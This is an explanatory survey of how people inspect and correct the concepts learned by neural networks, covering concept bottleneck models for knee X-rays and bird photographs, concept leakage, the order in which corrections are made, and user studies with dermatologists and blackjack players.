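# Editing and correcting the concepts a neural network has learned through human feedback

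## What a learned concept is and how a person can change it

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of a bird or the next word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to properties or categories that people have words for, such as a colour, a body part or a sign of disease. Researchers call these properties and categories concepts. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which introduced an image-recognition method of the same name, uses a definition from psychology, in which a concept is "the label of a set of things that have something in common". The label can apply to a whole picture (a park), an object in it (a tree) or one aspect of an object (the colour of a bird).

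*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns. The network's version of "grey" or "bone spur" may therefore differ from what a painter or a doctor means by the word. The methods described here let a person inspect that version and correct it. Much of the motivation comes from medicine. Clinicians hesitate to rely on a melanoma detector whose reasons they cannot check, according to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026). If the detector first reports whether it found dots or streaks on the skin, a clinician can look at the same picture and disagree. Feedback on a concept also carries over to every input in which that concept occurs, according to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of methods that put a person in the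 training loop.

### From input to activations

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. For a given input, the outputs of a layer's units are that layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this process as a recursion in which $a^{(0)} = x$ is the input, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ gives the activations of layer $l$, and the activations of the last layer are the output. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but each new input produces new activations. A person who wants to correct the network can change the weights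 or the activations.

A neural network builds up concepts layer by layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined individual units in the image classifier InceptionV1. Early layers contain units for edges and curves, and the curve units take input from simpler line and curve units below them. Later layers combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head, and wheels and windows into a car. Language models do something comparable with words. Given "dog", for example, a model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in its activations (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024).

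Olah and colleagues offered this picture as a speculative claim, and they acknowledge that many researchers are deeply sceptical of it. A unit that seems to detect an object may instead detect a texture that usually appears with the object, and it is hard to tell which from ordinary photographs.

### Four forms of concept representation

A concept representation is whatever inside the network stands for a concept. The simplest is a named unit, a single number that represents one concept. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Its designers label the training examples for every concept and train one unit to match each label. This is expensive, since a task with $m$ concepts needs $m$ times the annotation. Units can also acquire a recognisable meaning without anyone assigning it. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*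 (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes Network Dissection, a method for finding such units. It compares the image regions where a unit is most active with the regions that people have outlined as "wheel" or "leaf", and reports a match if the overlap is large enough.

A concept need not sit in one unit, and researchers were already discussing concepts spread over many units in the 1980s. If a layer has 500 units, its activations for one input are a point in a 500-dimensional space. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space, such that moving the point along it makes the concept more strongly present. To find the direction for "striped", one collects striped images and other images, records the layer's activations for both, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary is the concept direction. One can then compute how much the score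 for a class $k$ rises when the activations shift slightly along $v$:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which computes the score for class $k$ from them. If $k$ is "zebra" and $S_k(x)$ is positive, stripes raise this image's "zebra" score. Sparse autoencoders can give candidate directions without a predefined list of concepts. They are networks trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

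A boundary that separates striped from unstriped images shows that stripes can be detected from the network's activations, but not that the network uses that information. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often infer the second claim from the first. An earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the answer, so editing the "striped" direction may not change the answer.

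Networks tend to put similar things close together. Gupta and Narayanan mention early work in which red cars ended up near one another in the space of activations. The list of numbers a network computes for an object, or for one aspect of it, is called an encoding. A clustering algorithm can group neighbouring encodings and treat each group as a concept. The concept has no name at first. In the Neural Concept Binder, it has a code such as A3 until a person looks at some members of the group and recognises what they share.

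A system can also keep a few typical members of a group, or their average, and compare new inputs with those. Each stored encoding $e_l$ has a concept tag, and a new encoding $z$ receives the tag of the nearest $e_l$. The Neural Concept Binder keeps its stored examples in a table called the retrieval corpus. Other networks store prototypes that correspond to pieces of training images, and a prototype activates when part of a new image resembles it. Stored examples are easy to show to a person, but they can mislead. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prototype that activates on a yellow square. It might be responding to the colour, the shape or both, and a person can't tell which from the picture alone.

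### How a network's concepts depart from people's

A network may lack a concept it needs. Suppose a network identifies birds from a list of attributes that leaves out the shape of the beak. It cannot distinguish two species that differ only in the beak, even after a birdwatcher has corrected every attribute on the list. As Skirzyński and colleagues note, no intervention can correct a concept that is not in the set. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report the suspicion that when the list is too short, networks also pack extra information into the concepts they do have, which is called concept leakage. For example, the value for "yellow wing" might also hold clues about the species that have nothing to do with yellow wings.

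A network can also split what people consider one concept into two. In *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool for browsing the concepts in an image classifier, a "snow background" was found among pictures of huskies and a "snowy background" among pictures of wolves, though a person would call both snow. Someone might correct one of the two without knowing about the other.

A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these do not share some subtle property, because images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Switching off this unit to remove the network's concept of cats could well damage its recognition of cars.

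A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. If nearly all the wolves in a photograph collection stand in snow, then snow predicts "wolf" about as well as the animal does, and nothing in ordinary training makes the network rely on the animal instead. Watermarks are another standard example, because a network can identify a class by its watermark when the pictures of that class come from a source that adds one. Testing on pictures from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because the cue predicts the answer there too. A concept can also depend on such a cue, as when the value of a unit named "wing" depends partly on the branch behind the bird. Sinha and Zhang list this sensitivity to background as a known weakness of concept bottleneck models.

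Finally, a network can learn each concept correctly but place the concepts at the wrong distances from one another. If it places limes close to tennis balls and far from lemons, it may still label all three correctly, but anything that relies on these distances, such as a search for similar pictures, will go wrong. When encodings are close together for the network but not for the person looking at them, *Neural Concept Binder* treats this as a sign that the encoder, which produces them, needs work. Relabelling the groups would not be enough.

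### What the person supplies and where the change lands

Two questions separate the methods for correcting concepts: what does the person supply, and what part of the system changes as a result?

A person may correct a concept's value, for example by saying that the skin in a picture has no dots. They may also mark evidence, for instance by pointing out a part of a picture that the answer should not depend on. When concepts are represented by clusters or stored examples, the person can change the set of concepts itself, such as by merging two concepts for purple or deleting one that makes no sense. A similarity judgement requires less vocabulary than any of these, because the person only has to say that a lime is more like a lemon than like a tennis ball, without naming the reason.

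The smallest change a person can make affects a single prediction. Suppose a shadow in a photograph causes a detector to report dots on unmarked skin. In an intervention, the clinician replaces the value 1 for "dots" with 0, and the later part of the model recomputes the diagnosis. The detector itself does not change, so it will report dots again if the next patient's photograph has the same shadow. Skirzyński and colleagues also describe a less direct method, in which the user edits the photograph, for example by enhancing faint dots until the detector picks them up. This also affects only the prediction for that photograph.

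A revision is a lasting change to a concept representation, and it affects every later input. Some revisions edit entries in a stored table, for example to merge the two purples, and leave the network's weights unchanged. Others change the weights, usually through further training on the person's feedback. Training can fix faults that editing the table cannot, such as an encoder that places limes beside tennis balls, but its effects are harder to confine because the concepts can shift while the network trains. A mistaken revision keeps causing wrong answers until somebody finds it, whereas a mistaken intervention affects only one answer.

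### Changing a concept or changing its use

Many concept-based models compute their answer as a weighted sum. With concept activations $c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x)$, the score for class $y$ is

$$s_y(x) = \sum_j w_j^{(y)} c_j(x)$$

so a wrong answer can come from the concepts or from the weights $w$ that combine them. Bontempelli and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart, since they call for different feedback. Suppose a model takes a husky for a wolf because of snow. The snow concept may be faultless, active on snow and on nothing else. Then the person should object to the weight of snow in the score for "wolf" and leave the concept alone, because a class such as "winter" has a proper use for it. If a concept that is supposed to mean "pointed ears" becomes active on snow, the concept itself needs the correction.

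The first step in the procedure is to check whether the existing concepts include some that would be enough for the right answer and that are meaningful, easy to interpret and roughly independent of one another. If so, the person corrects the weights. If not, the person corrects the concepts, either by labelling examples or by marking which parts of an image should activate them. Labels alone may not be enough. For example, if every training picture with pointed ears also has snow in it, the labels fit "snow" as well as they fit "pointed ears".

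Correcting the weights can fail in two ways, as a toy example in the same paper shows. Half the images of one class contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but by accident all of them also contain a yellow square. A network allowed two prototypes for the class is likely to store the yellow square as one of them, say prototype 1, because it predicts the class perfectly. If the user objects and the designers penalise the network for giving weight to prototype 1, the network can learn the yellow square again as prototype 2. Prototype 1 may also come to represent something else during retraining, so that the penalty applies to a concept the user never objected to.

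Bontempelli and colleagues propose to remember the rejected concept in place of its number. For every concept $c$ in a memory $M$ of rejected ones, the penalty is

$$\sum_{c \in M} \sum_j w_j^2 \, \kappa(c, c_j)$$

where $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the current concept $c_j$ is to the rejected one. Everything then hangs on the measure of similarity. If two concepts count as similar whenever they are active on the same images, "wheel" and "licence plate" are nearly the same concept, because both turn up on cars, and a user who rejects one will suppress the other. Comparing where in the image each concept is active avoids this, at least when the two sit in different places. The paper sets all this out as a proposal and leaves the experiments to later work.

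### Real and simulated feedback

Many experiments on correcting concepts use simulated feedback. Researchers take the corrections from the dataset's labels or from an algorithm and give them to the model as if they came from a user. *Q-OIL* (2026), which concerns people who take over from a robot when it goes wrong, notes that studies with real users are slow to reproduce, so researchers can't test every variant of a method with them. With a dataset that has concept labels, researchers can get answers to thousands of queries at once and get the same answers when they repeat the experiment.

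Skirzyński and colleagues use three simulated correctors in their benchmark: one that always gives the true label, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that answers based on the image. The first shows how well a method works with correct answers. A method that fails with these is unlikely to work with people, who make mistakes. The second includes mistakes but spreads them evenly across concepts, whereas real people may be wrong more often on some concepts than on others. A corrector who is good on average but can only guess at the concept the model most often gets wrong will be of little use.

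*Q-OIL* raises the broader concern that a method tuned to a simulated user may not transfer to a real one. A simulation has to assume when the person intervenes and what they do. Simulating corrections to concepts requires further assumptions. Dataset labels do not show whether a doctor would notice that "bone spur" has the wrong value, interpret the term as the annotators did, or keep checking after forty correct predictions in a row. They also do not show how long the checking would take. Labels exist only for concepts that somebody has already defined, whereas a person facing an unnamed cluster must first work out what it represents.

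## Correcting predicted concepts in knee X-rays and bird photographs

Suppose a network grades the arthritis in a knee too severely because it mistakes an artefact in the X-ray for a bone spur. A radiologist may notice the error, but an ordinary network computes the grade directly from the pixels, so it has no separate bone spur prediction for her to correct. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a concept bottleneck model for this task, which first predicts clinical signs from the X-ray and then computes the grade only from those predictions. The radiologist can correct the prediction for bone spurs and get a new grade.

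By 2009, researchers had built models for faces and animals that predicted concepts before the answer, but networks trained to predict the answer directly soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues applied the earlier idea to modern networks and also studied how the answer changes when someone corrects the concepts.

### The model and its data

The model consists of two functions, one after the other:

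$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept values, and $f$ turns those values into the answer. Converting an existing network means resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and training each unit to match one concept.

Corrections work because $f$ receives only $\hat{c}$. If a network instead predicts the concepts alongside the answer, the concepts are just a second output, and changing them does not change the answer. If $f$ receives both the image and the concepts, a correction changes the answer, but $f$ may still receive evidence from the image for the bone spur that the radiologist has just rejected.

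Koh and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicted arthritis severity on a standard scale, here running from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts were graded clinical signs, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space at a particular place in the knee. The second task used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as a black wing or a certain beak shape.

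Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labeled the bird attributes, and they sometimes disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow was given that label.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, while $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true concepts:

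$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Sequential training uses the same $g$, but $f$ learns from the values that $g$ predicts, mistakes included:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

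The number $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the joint model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the labeled concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, it behaves like the sequential model. All three methods rely on the concept labels, so anyone who poisons the labels can corrupt the concepts the model learns.

The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues found before any correction. The X-ray error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. The bird error is the share of photographs for which the model named the wrong species.

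| Training | X-ray error (RMSE) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On the bird photographs, using concepts reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

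Using concepts also gave some protection against spurious features. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so $g$ was trained to predict it against many backgrounds.

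### One intervention, step by step

When the radiologist finds a wrong value $\hat{c}_j$ among the ten that $g$ predicted, she replaces it with the value $c_j$ that she considers true, and $f$ recomputes the grade. The other nine values stay the same, even if they are wrong for the same reason.

A small example with invented weights shows the effect. Suppose $f$ is

$$\text{severity} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{bone spur}$$

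and $g$ predicts a narrowing of 1 and a bone spur of 2. The severity is $0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6$. The radiologist sees no spur and enters 0, which brings the severity down to 0.8. If the true grade is 1, the error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

Correcting a concept to its true value can also make the answer worse. Suppose $g$ has also underestimated the narrowing, which is really 2. With both values right, the formula gives $0.2 + 1.2 + 0 = 1.4$. The original answer of 1.6 was close to this because the two mistakes partly cancelled out. Correcting only the spur moves the answer further away, and correcting the narrowing as well brings it to 1.4.

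For the X-rays, $f$ was actually a small three-layer network, so the effect of one concept could depend on the others. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum like the one above, the model was about as accurate before any corrections, but corrections helped less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Yes-or-no attributes need an extra step. For each attribute, $g$ produces a logit $\ell$, which can be any number, and $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it into a probability. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ reads the logits. A person who says "the wing is black" means a probability of 1, but no finite logit gives exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore used percentiles of the logits the model produced for that attribute across the training images. They entered the 95th percentile, a value that only 5% of the logits exceed, for "present" and the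 5th for "absent". If these percentiles were 3 and −4, the corrected probability would be about 0.95 for "present" and 0.02 for "absent".

This rule is makeshift, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, and it probably works badly for rare attributes. They kept every attribute that occurred in at least 10 of the 200 species, or 5%. For the rarest, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest score among birds with the attribute, so a correction to "present" may be rather weak. The independent model avoids the problem because its $f$ learned from zeros and ones, so a correction can use those values directly.

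### What the corrections achieved

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once all ten values had been replaced. This fits the way the models were trained. The independent model's $f$ learned from true concept values, which are all it receives after full correction. The $f$ of a sequential or joint model learned from predicted values, so true ones are somewhat unfamiliar input.

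One joint model performed slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Koh and colleagues had trained it with $\lambda = 0.01$, compared with 1 for their main X-ray model, so concept errors had little effect on its training.

For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person who named the wing's colour would settle every wing-colour attribute at once. A large gain required correcting several such groups. Corrections again worked best on the independent model, and they did not improve the joint model. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model whose $f$ took probabilities as input instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

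All of these corrections came from dataset labels. Most of the X-ray labels recorded one radiologist's reading, whereas two radiologists had graded the severity of each knee, with a procedure for settling important disagreements. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful human studies could show this.

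The bird results are harder to generalize to real use. The majority vote gave every bird of a species the same "true" attributes, so looking them up required already knowing the species. A female whose plumage differs from that of most photographed birds of her species would be assigned the majority's colours. A birdwatcher would describe the bird in the picture, sometimes wrongly, and might give $f$ a combination of attributes that matches no species on the list. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic for much the same reason.

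### Concept leakage

The joint model with the low $\lambda$ got worse because its concept values no longer matched the true concepts well. Concept leakage can cause the same failure even when every value is nearly right. Suppose two knees both have a true joint narrowing grade of 1, but one has severe arthritis and the other mild. During joint training, $g$ may learn to output 1.3 for the severe knee and 0.8 for the mild one. Both values are close to 1, so the concept loss is small, and $f$ can use the difference to tell the knees apart. A radiologist who enters exactly 1 for the severe knee corrects the narrowing grade but removes the extra 0.3 that $f$ used to recognize severe arthritis.

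Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training X-ray models with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of a single clinical sign could not determine the grade very well, with an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the sign. The joint models, which had to predict the sign from the image, reached 0.44 to 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. Their single unit must therefore have carried much more information than the sign it was named after. Independent models scored between 0.58 and 0.79, about the same as the predictors given the true sign.

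These joint models used $\lambda = 1$, the same setting at which Koh and colleagues' ten-concept model improved with corrections. Corrections can therefore help despite some leakage. The one-concept test probably also exaggerates the problem, because packing extra information into a single unit can reduce the training loss more than packing it into ten units that already describe the knee well.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) took a photograph of a green violetear, a type of hummingbird, and covered the parts that four of its attributes described. The scores for several of those attributes rose, and two of the four predictions were wrong, yet the model still named the right species. The information identifying the species must have reached $f$ by some route other than the visible parts, and leakage is a plausible one.

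Researchers also measure leakage with two impurity scores, both of which are better when lower. The oracle impurity score measures unwanted information inside individual concept values. The niche impurity score measures unwanted information spread across the whole set of concepts, which checking one concept at a time could miss.

### Attempts to reduce leakage

The simplest remedy is to train $g$ and $f$ independently. Encoding information about the answer then does not reduce $g$'s concept loss, and $f$ never learns to use such information. Margeloiu and colleagues thought this might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. On the bird photographs, however, its error was about four percentage points higher than that of joint training.

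Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the accuracy and remove the leakage. They used mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells one about $B$. Let $X$ be the image, $Z$ the network's activations before the concept layer, $C$ the concepts and $Y$ the answer. Training then aims to maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

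The last term penalises concept values that carry detail from the image, while the other two reward values that stay related to the activations and help predict the answer. The researchers had to approximate these quantities and tested two ways of doing so.

On a jointly trained bird model with continuous concept values, the version of the penalty that estimates $I(X;C)$ directly cut the oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.00, but the niche impurity score fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. Species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%, and average accuracy over a series of simulated corrections rose from about 54% to 65%. An independently trained model with yes-or-no concept values had an oracle score of 3.77 and a niche score of 65.2 without the penalty. Adding the penalty barely lowered either score, although species accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1%. On a dataset of animals, several models became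 slightly less accurate with the penalty.

It is less clear that the method works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the plain concept bottleneck models retained less information about the image than the penalised ones. They suggest that the plain models discard useful detail along with the noise. If so, the penalty on image information can't by itself explain the improvement.

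Huang and colleagues changed how the layers that produce the concepts are trained. They added a penalty that encouraged the network's filters, which detect patterns across an image, to form distinct groups. The filters in each group were active together. On the bird photographs, the new model's species accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 65.3% for a standard model, and its concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. With only a tenth of the concept labels, the new model kept 92% of its species accuracy, while the standard model kept 16%, a difference that matters where experts have to do the labelling.

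The effect on corrections was modest. True corrections helped the new model nearly as much as the standard one, and false corrections hurt it more than they hurt a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers. A strong response to both true and false corrections suggests that the model's answer depends on the concepts. Huang and colleagues do not claim to have measured leakage directly, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

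### Corrections in newer models

Later models often take their concepts from a language model and their labels from another network, which avoids human annotation. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. One layer converts an image into concept values, and another does the same for a class name. The model picks the class whose values best match the image's, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. For the bird photographs it uses 370 concepts, and an object detector labeled which of them appear in each picture.

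Correcting this model by replacing all the concept values of an image with the labels, 1 for present and 0 for absent, cut bird accuracy from 76.46% to 58.64%. Shi and colleagues then tried adding a fixed amount to every concept labelled as present and leaving the others unchanged. They set the amount as a multiple of $\delta$, which only the strongest 10% of positive concept activations exceed.

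| Edit | Bird accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
| Replace all values with labels | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |
| Add $0.5\delta$ to present concepts | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Add $\delta$ | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Add $2\delta$ | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |

The best edit corrected the answers for about 827 of the 5,790 test photographs and made about 439 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 388. Stronger edits fixed about the same share of the errors but made many more correct answers wrong. Shi and colleagues think full replacement failed because it discards the concepts' original strengths, creates input unlike anything in training, and relies on a detector that misses some concepts that are present. A missed concept does more harm under full replacement, which sets its value to 0, than under the gentler edit, which leaves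 the value unchanged.

To test whether the concepts' meaning mattered, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the same number of values rose in each picture but for the wrong concepts. Bird accuracy fell to 53.54%, so raising an arbitrary set of values does not explain the gain. The correct labels could still help by giving away the species. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts on the list for the true class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way, a hummingbird picture could be corrected only with concepts from the hummingbird list, and part of the gain would come from knowing the answer in advance.

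Shi and colleagues also corrected a few errors by hand. Their model tended to label barber chairs as barbershops, partly because "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop". They traced this to the language model that had scored how well concepts fit class names. After they gave both classes the same value for "a customer", five predictions in a sample of 100 became right and two became wrong. This edit changed how the model used the concept but not how it detected it, and the customer may well have been in the picture.

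Corrections have made some other models less accurate. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, January 2026) compared three models on the bird photographs, replacing between 0 and 110 predicted concepts with the true values. Accuracy fell for PCBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network, and for CSS, which aims to align concepts better with images. Only the researchers' own model, SL-CBM, improved. It produces a map of where each concept appears in the image, and training ties the concept's value to that map.

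Zhang and colleagues conclude that corrections can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully. Their other results fit this, since SL-CBM identified 83.7% of the birds' concepts, compared with 69.4% for PCBM and 59.2% for CSS. A mismatch of scale may also be the cause, because some of these models compute a concept value as a similarity, which need not lie between 0 and 1. In Shi and colleagues' model, fully replacing predicted values with zeros and ones did considerable damage. The comparison doesn't settle which of the two causes is at work, but it gives reason not to assume that corrections will work in every model with named concepts.

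### Which concept to correct first

A radiologist can check ten values, but few people would check 112 attributes for every photograph. The gain from a correction therefore depends on which concept the person checks first.

Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray concepts in a fixed order. To set it, they corrected each concept on its own in a separate set of labelled X-rays and ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. The order is easy to apply, but it starts with the same concept for every knee, even when the model has already predicted that concept correctly. For the birds, they had already used the separate set for training, so they chose attribute groups at random. Many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question, which may be one reason it took several to produce a large gain.

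Other rules choose a concept separately for each image. Zhang and colleagues tested several on their three models. One picks the concept whose prediction is most uncertain, and another picks the concept that contributes most to the answer. For example, a model might give a black wing a probability of 0.5, when the wing colour could shift the species score by only 0.1. It might give its predicted beak shape a probability of 0.9, when a mistake there would shift the score by 2. The first rule would pick the wing and the second the beak. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its effect gives 0.05 for the wing and 0.2 for the beak, so it is better to ask about the beak here.

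Another rule picks the concept with the largest prediction error. It is useful for comparison in simulations, but a real user could not apply it, because calculating the error requires the true value that the user is supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking concepts by a score for how well their image maps explain the prediction, but this did not help much.

Koh and colleagues suggested asking about the concept whose answer would, on average, be most informative about the case. If only two species remain plausible and they differ in throat colour, it is most useful to ask about the throat, however uncertain the model's predictions about the wing are. They left this for later work, along with how a model could learn from a correction and avoid the same mistake on the next image.

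All these rules assume that the person can answer. A blurred or half-hidden wing may leave both the model and the birdwatcher uncertain. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would then select the concepts people find hardest to judge.

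## What happened when dermatologists and card players made the corrections

The X-ray and bird corrections came from dataset labels, so nobody had to notice a wrong concept or decide what its value should be. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people do both. The researchers describe their two studies as the first in which people worked on a task together with a concept bottleneck model. In one, dermatology specialists diagnosed skin lesions, and in the other, lay people played blackjack.

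### The two tasks

Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether the lesions in ten photographs were malignant melanomas or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then a diagnosis. Its diagnosis was right for 88.5% of its test images but only 70% of the images in the study. All the specialists saw the model's diagnosis and concept predictions, and could change the concepts. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. No specialist worked without the model, so the study cannot show how much it helped.

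The blackjack study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. Each played 15 games, the first without any help. The model used a picture of the cards to predict concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. It then suggested taking another card, stopping or surrendering. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it.

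Half the players used an accurate model, which chose the correct move for 98.9% of its test pictures. The other half used an inaccurate one, which was right for only 81.3% because it had been trained on aces and sevens with a different design. Each half was split into four groups of 13. One group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts, and a fourth could change them and also saw saliency maps.

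Each concept had a slider running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model recomputed its answer whenever someone moved one. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as error correction if the person changed that concept only once for the picture and left it at 0.1 or below, or at 0.9 or above. They counted everything else as exploratory adjustment, such as moving a slider back and forth to see when the diagnosis changed. This rule can misclassify corrections, since a dermatologist who stops at 0.7 because she is fairly sure she sees scale is correcting the model but counts as exploring.

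### How people used the sliders

Seven of the 12 specialists made a total of 93 interventions, and two of them made almost 60 of these. By the researchers' rule, 48 of the 93 were error corrections and 45 were exploratory. Among the 52 card players who had sliders, 23 made a total of 243 interventions, of which 83 were error corrections and 160 were exploratory. About two thirds of the players' interventions were on the inaccurate model.

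The specialists with saliency maps made only 11 interventions, all exploratory. Furby and colleagues suggest that these specialists had already learned enough about the model from the maps.

People moved the sliders less as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or because the novelty had worn off. Fading novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the card players still made about two corrections per move when the model had misidentified a concept.

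### Agreement rose, accuracy hardly changed

| | With interventions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists: agreed with the model | 78.1% | 81.8% |
| Specialists: correct diagnosis | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Card players: agreed with the model | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| Card players: correct move | 84.7% | 83.3% |

The agreement figures compare images or moves, while the accuracy figures compare people. The published table swaps the last two numbers, apparently by mistake, since every subgroup of players who intervened scored at least 83.4%.

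The card players' higher agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.041), meaning that a difference this large would turn up about 4% of the time if interventions had no effect. The differences in accuracy were not significant, either for the specialists (p = 0.46) or for the card players compared with others who had sliders and left them alone (p = 0.195).

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust, but their measure makes this hard to judge because it counts a match with any answer the model gave for that picture, including answers it gave after a player had moved a slider. The players intervened on 60 moves. On 46 of these (76.7%), they chose what the model had suggested at the start, which is almost the same rate as on moves without interventions. In the other six matches, they agreed only with an answer that their own changes had produced. Some may have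 changed their minds after learning something from the model, while others may have moved the sliders until the model gave the answer they already had in mind.

A player can agree with the model and still play badly if she changes a correct concept to a wrong value and follows the new suggestion. Furby and colleagues warn of this misplaced trust because agreement rose among players with the accurate model, but accuracy did not.

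The researchers think the specialists trusted the model too much when they did not intervene. On images where they used no sliders, the specialists agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the study's images. On images where they did intervene, they agreed with its first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that interventions helped them judge the model's reliability. But the model gives its first diagnosis before any intervention, so a simpler reading is that specialists used the sliders when they already disagreed with it.

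Seeing the concepts may have helped more than changing them. Players who saw concepts but had no sliders chose the correct move 91.0% of the time with the accurate model, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The difference across both models was barely significant ($p = 0.042$).

### Why the corrections achieved so little

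One possible reason is that people made too few corrections to matter. The specialists corrected the model on 32 of 120 images, and the card players on 60 moves in 728 games. Only 14 of the specialists' 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changed its suggested move. Even if every changed answer had been an improvement, average accuracy could not have risen by much.

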